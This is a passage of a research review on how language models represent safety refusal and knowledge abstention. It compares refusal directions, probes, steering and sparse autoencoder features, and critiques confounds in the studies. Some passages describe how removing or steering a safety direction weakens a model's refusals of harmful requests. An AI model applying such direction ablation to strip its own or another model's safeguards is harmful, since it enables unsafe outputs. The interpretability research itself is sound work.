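- For the safety refusal, the number belongs to Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's apartment building. The acceptable control asks for the number of the building's management office.

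They computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour in the three models from the first table and in copies fine-tuned for both kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked between a quarter and halfway through the network. It was slightly lower in the fine-tuned copies, so the extra training didn't create the overlap. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, had similarities of 0.78 and 0.72, and a separate set of 125 examples based on XSTest gave 0.76 on Qwen3.5-9B.

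The finding is therefore quite robust, but the controls may inflate it. In the example, both controls replace a person with an official body. This was probably common, because the instructions for generating the controls recommended public institutions for both behaviours. Both directions could then partly reflect the difference between individuals and institutions, which would make them more similar for a reason unrelated to refusal.

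The selection of prompts adds another kind of overlap. All six models declined every refusal prompt and answered every control, so both directions must include any difference between a model that is about to decline and one that is about to answer. This similarity is real, but it could be as shallow as a tendency to start with "I'm sorry".

Ninety of the 213 prompt sets also belong to sensitive categories such as surveillance, document forgery, fraud, hacking, weapons and malware. A question about an invented target in one of these categories may seem suspicious as well as unanswerable, so the model may decline partly for safety reasons. Ordinary trivia about invented people would be a cleaner test of missing knowledge.

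To measure the overlap in another way, Son and colleagues split each unit-length direction into a part along the line midway between the two directions and a part at right angles to it. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. But these lengths follow directly from the cosine c:

common part = √((1 + c) / 2)

specific part = √((1 − c) / 2)

The "common part" values add no evidence beyond the cosine. Two perpendicular directions would have a common part of 0.71, and Aaliyan's average cosine of 0.049 would give 0.72.

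### Why safety probes transfer better

At the peak layer, a probe trained on safety refusal correctly classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts and their controls. A probe trained on knowledge abstention correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts and their controls, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusal relies more on the shared component.

Part of the gap arises because the safety prompts are harder to classify. Probes trained and tested on them were 82% to 86% accurate, compared with 95% to 96% for knowledge prompts. Measured against these baselines, the safety probe lost 9 to 16 points in transfer and the knowledge probe lost 20 to 27, so a smaller asymmetry remains. The asymmetry also appeared in the newer models, in the XSTest-based examples and when Son and colleagues reversed the order of the two kinds of training.

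The asymmetry may be due more to the prompts than to refusal. The knowledge prompts involve invented or unverifiable targets, and a probe that detects these would miss the safety prompts, whose targets are realistic. The threshold may also be wrong for the other behaviour, as happened with probes for missing text. Reporting AUC as well as accuracy would show how much of the gap is due to the threshold.

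### The "commit-then-specify" account

Son and colleagues propose that a mechanism shared by knowledge refusal and safety refusal first triggers the refusal, and that the model's last layers then encode the reason for it. To test this, they took the part of the final layer's direction that was specific to knowledge refusal and projected the knowledge and safety directions from earlier layers onto it. Both projections stayed near zero through most of the network and separated only in the last few layers. The separation was still concentrated in late layers when they used other layers as the reference.

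They also applied the matrix that turns final activations into word scores. The common direction raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" on the knowledge side from words such as "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side.

This fits their account, but a model settles on its next word in the last layers, so the late signal may reflect how the model will phrase its explanation rather than when it identifies the reason. The behaviours also differ much earlier. The two directions are still 37 to 46 degrees apart at the peak layer, and the gap in probe transfer is present from the early layers.

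A model plausibly detects a specific problem with a prompt, then commits to declining it, and then chooses its words. "I don't know" and safety refusal could share the middle stage, which could include the "can't answer" features that are active by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Steering experiments give some support for a shared stage. Adding either direction at the peak layer made the fine-tuned models decline more control prompts of both kinds. The effect was strongest in Llama and weakest in Gemma. But these experiments only added directions, so they don't show that either behaviour needs the shared component, or that the shared component comes first. To test the proposed order, one could block that component in the middle layers and check whether the specific signals still appear in the late layers.

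### Different directions with similar effects

Directions can also have similar effects without being alike. *There Is More to Refusal* steered three models along each of eleven directions. At the main steering strength, every direction made Gemma-2-9B decline at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. The paper concludes that the directions all act as a single control that mainly changes how often the model declines.

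At that strength, the model declines almost everything, so any effective direction would look the same. At 60% of that strength, the four non-safety directions made Gemma decline between 47% and 71% of the harmless prompts, while the other seven made it decline at least 96%. The researchers acknowledge that the directions differ at moderate strengths. These differences could arise because some directions have a stronger effect than others for the same amount of steering, so they don't rule out a shared control.

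Two perpendicular directions could both lead a model to decline. Suppose a model declines whenever x + y is above 4, where x measures how harmful a request seems and y how unfamiliar its subject is. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of zero, but adding 5 along either makes the model decline a request that started at (0, 0). Setting x to zero would leave its replies about unfamiliar subjects unchanged. A cosine measured before the two signals are combined would therefore not show that they lead to the same decision.

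The directions did affect the reasons Gemma gave for declining. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it treat harmful prompts as unclear in 76% of its refusals. Steering along the direction for unqualified professional advice made it give safety or ethical reasons every time.

To check whether topic explained this, the researchers rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject and computed new directions. In the clearest case, the number of replies citing the model's own limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewrites didn't have this effect, so the directions seem to only partly reflect the type of refusal.

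The researchers also report a shared core of sparse autoencoder features. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. They found 878 to 893 features on all eleven lists, depending on the layer. These counts can't all be right, because their tables include pairs of lists that share as few as 731 features.

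The ranking may also exaggerate the overlap. Most features are zero at any one token, so many of the top 1,000 may never have been active in either group. Those features would tie with a score of zero, and the sorting could place the same ones on every list. Counting only features with a clearly positive score would give a more reliable estimate.

### Whether changing one behaviour changes the other

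For steering a model, the side effects of changing a direction matter more than its cosine similarity to other directions. Changing a safety direction can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, and the same experiments can test whether abstention changes too. In Aaliyan's main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the abstention rate did not change significantly, going from 82% to 88%. This is good evidence that abstention in that model doesn't depend on the safety direction.

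It is still uncertain how safety would change if a developer made the model say "I don't know" less often. In Aaliyan's experiment, a probe for missing knowledge classified held-out examples perfectly, but removing the corresponding direction had only a weak effect on abstention, so the experiment can't answer this question.

*There Is More to Refusal* found more dependence between the behaviours. When the researchers removed a safety direction from Gemma, it declined only 34% to 45% of the non-safety requests it had previously declined, such as vague ones and ones beyond its abilities. In another test, on prompts pooled from all the categories, about 75% of the non-safety refusals remained. The result evidently depends on the choice of prompts and direction, and neither test specifically covers missing knowledge.

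Itai and colleagues also found that steering had side effects in Qwen3-4B. The direction for ambiguous queries affected abstention on invented entities but not on harmful requests. The directions for missing knowledge and human values each affected abstention from both of the other causes. In one example, the model answered that it didn't recall an invented film character called Susie Trenton. After they steered against the human-values direction, it named an actress who had supposedly played her.

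The cosine between the two directions is symmetric, so it can't explain this asymmetry. The starting rates may explain part of it. The unsteered model refused every harmful request, so it may have been far from complying. Steering along another direction could have moved it closer to complying without changing any reply. Testing only clearly harmful requests after steering could therefore miss a loss of caution that would show up on borderline requests.

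A developer could try to limit side effects by removing the safety component from the missing-knowledge direction before using it. If r is the unit missing-knowledge direction and s the unit safety direction at the same layer, the adjusted direction is:

r′ = r − (r·s) s

Steering along r′ leaves the score on s unchanged at that layer, although later layers could still combine the two signals. r′ keeps 98% of r's length when the cosine between r and s is 0.19, but only 66% when it is 0.75. If r′ changed abstention much less than r did, even after rescaling to the same length, that would suggest much of the original effect came from the part of r shared with safety refusal. None of the four studies reports this test.

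## Tests of whether the direction tracks knowledge or surface features

Even without its safety component, a missing-knowledge direction may reflect differences in the questions' wording, their topics or how strange the names in them look, as well as missing knowledge.

### Five rival explanations

Each of these differences could explain a probe's accuracy or a direction's effect, and each makes a prediction that a study can check:

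| The direction may track | Test | Result if this explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or length | Classify by words or token counts alone | The text does as well as the activations |
| Topic or kind of question | Compare questions within one topic and format | The signal disappears within a topic |
| A rare or invented-looking name | Use real but obscure names | Obscure real names look like famous ones |
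| General difficulty | Compare models that know different facts | Scores follow the question, not the model |
| Readiness to write refusal words | Use a model that hardly ever declines | The signal disappears |

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) ran several of these tests on Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The prompts asked who or what each name referred to. Each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians) had 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. A linear probe separated famous from invented names with an AUC of at least 0.99 in every category and model.

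The number of tokens in an athlete's name also separated the two groups, with an AUC of 0.68 in the two smaller models and 0.61 in the two larger ones, which tokenize text differently. Name length therefore explains little of the probe's success here, though a probe with an AUC of 0.68 on the smaller models would have done no better than counting tokens.

The wording of the prompts mattered more. The Polish prompts used one question word for people and another for cities, and probes trained on people did worse on cities. When Brzezinka used the same neutral question for both, the AUC on cities rose to at least 0.999.

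A measure of the concentration of activity within a layer separated famous names from obscure real ones with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00, so the signal was not just a reaction to made-up names. It can't have been readiness to refuse either, because the models almost never refused. Their 2,520 answers about athletes included two refusals and one hedged reply.

Models that do decline are harder to interpret. Kazei's probe had concentrated on the words that open refusals. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes a similar problem with hallucination detectors, which are better at flagging replies that express uncertainty than at flagging confabulations, so a detector can score well without detecting many confabulations. It also found that, among uncertainty-based methods, those using internal states were best at detecting confabulations, so they aren't just detecting hedging words.

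Difficulty is the hardest of the five to rule out. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models that knew different trivia and showed that P(IK) depends partly on the model, but the differences were small.

### What the question reveals by itself

A probe reads activations that contain information about the question as well as about the model. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe three ways in which the question alone can help predict whether an answer will be right:

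- The model may know some subjects better than others. In ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B got nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others.
- The format affects the odds. A model that guesses on a question with two options will be right about half the time.
- The reference answers may be incomplete. If the dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, it marks other correct answers as wrong, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

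They also object to using SelfAware to measure a model's knowledge of its own limits. The dataset labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for every model, whatever it knows about mountains. A classifier could learn this label without any information about the model.

To separate the two sources, Seo and colleagues estimate how well a predictor does from the question alone and subtract this from its full performance:

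model's contribution ≈ performance with both − performance with the question alone

They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on the question. This is plausible, but the subtraction can understate what the model contributes. Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time using only the question, 72% using only information about the model, and 75% using both. The subtraction attributes 5 points to the model, even though information about the model predicts better alone than the question does. The two sources overlap because models tend to be able to answer easy questions.

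### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also do well by memorising its training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. In its main example, a probe predicts each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activation for that word.

For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

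selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so the network's accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4.

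Abstention studies can't use this control unchanged. Words recur, but a question usually appears only once, so no probe could predict random labels on new questions. The labels have to be assigned by something that recurs, such as topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses positions in a model's reasoning. It gives each position a random label in one control, and shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position in another.

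The second control would work well for topics. Suppose that half of a dataset's questions are about sport and half about history, and that 90% of the sport questions are unanswerable but only 10% of the history ones. A probe that detects nothing but the topic has an AUC of:

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

Shuffling the labels within each topic preserves the percentage of each label in that topic, so a control probe trained on the shuffled labels could still score about 0.90. If the real probe scored 0.92, most of that score could come from the topic.

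Shuffling the labels also shows how much a researcher can raise the AUC by trying many layers and reporting the best. Brzezinka shuffled the labels repeatedly, choosing the best layer again each time, and one shuffle in twenty reached an AUC of about 0.70 to 0.74. With 84 names in a comparison and at least 32 layers to choose from, a fairly high AUC can arise by chance.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks can be too unlike language. In the control, a word such as "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so memorising is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control comes only from the probe. Its method scored 74.5% on random tags, although other tests suggested that it relied little on its own learning. The score may instead reflect how easily words can be identified from the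 model's activations.

A limit that matters more for abstention is that a probe that reads a question's length can be highly selective in Hewitt and Liang's sense. Length and topic are real properties of a question, and a model may represent them clearly, so researchers still have to think of each confound and control for it.

### Sparse autoencoders and transfer

If a probe or feature represents answerability in general, it should work on unanswerable questions of many kinds. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with five datasets:

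- SQuAD and IDK contain passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer.
- BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about passages. Its makers created the unanswerable ones by combining questions with passages from similar examples.
- The equation set gives the values of some variables and asks for a result. In one unanswerable case, it defines n and u and then asks for n × t.
- The celebrity set mentions an article about an actor and asks whether the model knows the actor's age. The answerable prompts name well-known actors such as Gerard Butler. The unanswerable ones use random combinations of common first and last names, such as Tania Scott.

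Linear probes trained on the residual stream at the last token of 2,000 SQuAD examples were right about 90% of the time on new SQuAD questions. The best single SAE features, each fitted with a slope and an intercept, were right about 80% of the time. These features were chosen from about 131,000 because they best separated the same 2,000 examples.

The results on other datasets were mixed. At layer 31, the linear probe and several features did well on equations. A few features matched the probe on IDK, and some also did fairly well on the celebrity set, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ. At layer 20, results were generally worse. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but not on the other datasets.

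Heindrich and colleagues found better features when they searched each dataset separately. For each dataset, they found one that was more than 80% accurate, but these were not the features that the search on SQuAD had selected. A feature that detects one kind of unanswerable question may therefore be specific to that kind, even when its description sounds general.

The probe may fail on the celebrity set because it detects whether the supplied text contains the answer. Neither the prompt about Butler nor the one about Scott contains an age, so such a probe should classify both as unanswerable and be right exactly half the time. The failure fits a distinction between missing text and missing knowledge better than it fits a single direction for answerability.

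Thresholds may explain some of the other failures. Heindrich and colleagues trained probes on different samples of SQuAD and got very similar directions, but the probes' accuracy on other datasets varied a lot. A small shift in the threshold could cause this variation, as it did in Lavi and colleagues' experiments. Heindrich and colleagues report accuracy but not AUC, so their results don't show how much of the variation came from thresholds.

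Five alternative wordings of the SQuAD instructions had little effect on the probe or the features. The probe evidently did not depend on the exact wording of the instructions, although it could still have depended on something in the questions and passages.

### Errors about familiar people

Questions about famous people offer a different test, because a model can recognise a name and still get the fact wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of error. An associated error draws on something the model has learned about the person. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace. An unassociated error has no such basis. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may name Portland as her birthplace.

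They asked the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They then sorted the answers in four steps:

1. Mark each answer as correct or wrong.
2. Run the prompt again while blocking attention to the person's name, so that later tokens can't draw on it.
3. Measure how much the probabilities of the next token change.
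4. Count an error as associated if the change is larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

The measure in the third step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M is their average, then:

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

JS is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities have no token in common. If blocking reduces one token's probability from 90% to 10% and the remaining probability goes to a single other token, JS is about 0.53.

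Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers:

| AUC on Llama 3 8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the end of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
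| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

On Mistral, the last-token probe had an AUC of 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones. Checking whether repeated answers agreed also worked less well on associated errors, with AUCs on Llama of 0.84 and 0.62. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true.

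The page-view row is perhaps the most important one for abstention, because page views contain no information about the model's activations yet identify unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. For the least popular people, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 5% were correct. For the most popular, 34% were unassociated errors, 14% were associated errors and 52% were correct. A probe trained on ordinary mistakes could therefore mostly detect how much the model has learned about the person.

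Part of the contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues labelled the errors. They defined unassociated errors as those where blocking the name had little effect, so anything that tracks the name's influence should separate those errors from correct answers. They point out that corrupting the activations for the name or for the last token also affects associated errors and correct answers more than unassociated errors. But corrupting the name changes the answer largely through the same attention, so this evidence is only partly independent. The result with page views is more independent, because popularity played no part in the labels.

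The AUC of 0.69 for associated errors isn't clear evidence of a signal for truth either. All of these errors lie above the average divergence for correct answers, while many correct answers lie below it. If half of the correct answers lie below the average and the other half have the same distribution as the associated errors, divergence alone would give an AUC of 0.75. A probe could then reach 0.69 by detecting only how strongly the name affects the answer.

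These experiments also help with the earlier question of whether a probe measures knowledge or confidence. The models tended to put most of the probability on a few tokens for both associated errors and correct answers. The probes had trouble telling the two apart, which we would expect if they measured confidence rather than knowledge.

### What refusal training picks up

Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to decline, training one version on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. This version declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. It declined only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those Llama had answered correctly.

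This matters most for famous people. Of every 100 questions about the most popular group in the study, the model would originally have got 52 right and made 14 associated and 34 unassociated errors. If the same refusal rates applied to this group, the trained model would make about 10 associated and 6 unassociated errors, raising the share of associated errors from 29% to 62%, and would lose about 15 correct answers. The remaining errors would be fewer but harder for the same kind of probe to detect.

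When trained on associated errors instead, the model declined only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the activations for associated errors, which vary from person to person and overlap with those for correct answers. That could explain the result, but the training was also fairly light, with one pass through 2,000 examples. More training might have raised the 33%, but this would be useful only if the model didn't also decline questions it had answered correctly at the same increasing rate.

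Brzezinka's later results with Bielik also separate familiarity from accuracy. In both the smallest and largest models, the signal distinguished famous from invented athletes almost perfectly. But the smallest model gave consistently correct descriptions of none of the 42 famous athletes under a strict standard and only 6 under a lenient one, compared with 19 and 33 for the largest. The strict counts are probably too low because the judge could penalise answers cut off at 64 tokens. Even so, a signal that is nearly perfect in both models can't be measuring how accurately they describe the athletes.

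Probes for distinguishing right from wrong answers gave inconsistent results when the test was limited to famous athletes. The best probe, in the largest model, had an AUC of 0.93, but another scored lower than a probe could reach with shuffled labels. Agreement among five sampled answers separated right from wrong better than the concentration measure did, with an AUC of up to 0.87. Recognising a person and answering reliably seem to produce different signals.

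### Building minimal pairs

To keep surface differences out of their directions, Itai and colleagues built their minimal pairs for missing knowledge in three stages, using the language model Kimi K3:

1. Extract invented people, places, works and other entities from FictionalQA, a dataset about a fictional world, and sort them by type.
2. Take a question from Natural Questions, mark its main entity as a slot, and fill the slot with an invented entity of the same type.
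3. Remove pairs that break rules on length and similarity. Then have Kimi K3 check that the new entity isn't real and that the rest of the question has the same structure.

Of the 1,000 planned pairs, 767 passed. Ambiguous questions were made by removing a detail or swapping in a name with several meanings, and 1,199 of 1,200 pairs passed. For human values, 377 of 500 passed.

For comparison, they computed directions from unmatched questions. For missing knowledge, for example, they contrasted unmodified FictionalQA questions with Natural Questions, which differ in topic and style as well as in whether their entities exist. On the same test questions, the unmatched directions changed abstention and over-abstention less than the matched directions did for all three causes, whether the researchers added or subtracted them. The matched directions had noticeable effects even at low strengths.

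This supports matching, but there are two reasons to interpret the size of the difference cautiously. The first is that a style component can dilute the unmatched direction. Suppose an unmatched difference in means is (3, 4), where the first coordinate affects abstention and the second reflects only style. Scaled to length one, it becomes (0.6, 0.8). Steering with a strength of 16 then moves the activation by only 9.6 along the first coordinate, compared with 16 for a direction with no style component. The unmatched direction could therefore contain the same abstention signal and only need a higher steering strength.

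Second, the test questions came from the same procedure as the minimal pairs, which gave the matched directions an advantage. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how well their directions work on other data. Testing both kinds of direction at several strengths on a third set of questions would be fairer.

Matching also controls only for the parts of the question that the researchers leave unchanged. Removing "2006" to make a question ambiguous also makes it shorter. Replacing *Pride and Prejudice* with *Starlight Reverie* keeps the question's form but changes the title's length in tokens, how often its words occur together and whether the model has seen it before.

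In every missing-knowledge pair, the unfamiliar name is also the one the model has no facts about. A direction that tracks unfamiliar names would therefore separate the pairs equally as well as one that tracks missing facts, and testing on pairs of the same kind can't distinguish the two. Son and colleagues' shared templates have the same limit, because their knowledge prompts are also about invented or unverifiable targets.

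### Evidence that more than the name matters

Name familiarity can't explain every abstention direction. Kamiński and colleagues' probes worked on MuSiQue, where the answerable and unanswerable versions of a question contain the same names. Lavi and colleagues' directions, which were derived from passages, also transferred with new thresholds to SelfAware's philosophical and subjective questions, where unfamiliar names should play little part. Name familiarity is mainly a concern for directions meant to detect missing knowledge.

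Itai and colleagues found that steering with the direction for ambiguity also affected abstention over missing knowledge, and vice versa. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.163 at the layers where each worked best, and they became more similar in deeper layers. If the missing-knowledge direction represented only unfamiliar names, it would be odd for it to affect the ambiguous questions, which are about real things and contain no such names.

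But these results would also occur if the direction combined name familiarity with a general tendency to decline to answer, because adding it would then raise abstention on every kind of question. The two directions could share the part that affects the reply while the rest of each reflects unrelated cues. Transfer between causes is therefore better evidence for a shared influence on behaviour than for a representation of missing facts.

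### A familiar name with a missing fact

A better test would vary the name and the fact separately. It needs questions in four groups, with A, B, C and D standing for their average scores along the direction:

| | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | A | B |
| Obscure name | C | D |

The separate effects of the fact and the name are then:

fact effect = ½ × [(B − A) + (D − C)]

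name effect = ½ × [(C − A) + (D − B)]

Suppose A is 0 and D is 4. If the direction tracks only the missing fact, B is 4 and C is 0, so the fact effect is 4 and the name effect is 0. If it tracks only the unfamiliar name, B is 0 and C is 4, so the fact effect is 0 and the name effect is 4. Comparing real entities with invented ones measures only D − A, which is 4 in both cases. In general, D − A is the sum of the two effects, so adding more such pairs cannot separate them.

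The groups need the same mix of questions. If the familiar names came with questions about birthplaces and the obscure ones with questions about spouses, the kind of question would be another confound. The questions should also avoid facts that the model could guess from a name, such as nationality, because a correct guess would look like knowledge.

Obscure people about whom a model knows a specific fact are hard to find, so researchers could invent a hundred people and fine-tune a model on two facts about each, chosen at random from birth year, birthplace, employer and spouse. Every name would then be about equally familiar, and each kind of question would be answerable for some people but not others. If questions about the facts left out of training still scored higher along a direction for missing knowledge, name familiarity couldn't explain the difference. Researchers could then add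 and subtract the direction to test whether it also controls which of these questions the model declines.

Several studies come close to making this comparison. Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuning raised KEEN's scores without changing the names, but it taught the model about each subject as a whole, so the names became more familiar too. The later signal that Ferrando and colleagues found, at the end of the question, could reflect the specific fact, but they didn't test several facts about the same person. The errors that Cheang and colleagues call "associated" mostly involve familiar people and missing or confused facts, and their probes had trouble separating these errors from correct answers.

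Cheang and colleagues may already have enough data for a fuller version of this test, because they have correct answers about their least popular subjects and many unassociated errors about their most popular ones. Training a probe on all the data and measuring its AUC separately within each popularity group would show how much of the 0.93 remains when fame is roughly constant. Brzezinka's study graded answers only for famous athletes, so it can't provide the data on obscure ones.

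Researchers could also change what a model knows without changing the question. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay et al., 2026) found neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to one particular entity. Suppressing such a neuron disrupted recall of facts about its entity but not about other entities. If suppressing it also raised the score of a question about that entity along a missing-knowledge direction, the question's wording, length and topic couldn't be the cause. The test would not show whether the direction tracks recognition of the name or knowledge of the fact, though, since suppressing the neuron may make the whole entity unfamiliar.

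The closest examples so far come from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study, where Mistral 7B's scores for the birth years of A. A. Milne and Jim Carter fit the familiarity of the name better than knowledge of the fact. But these are only two examples, and the researchers picked them from the extremes.
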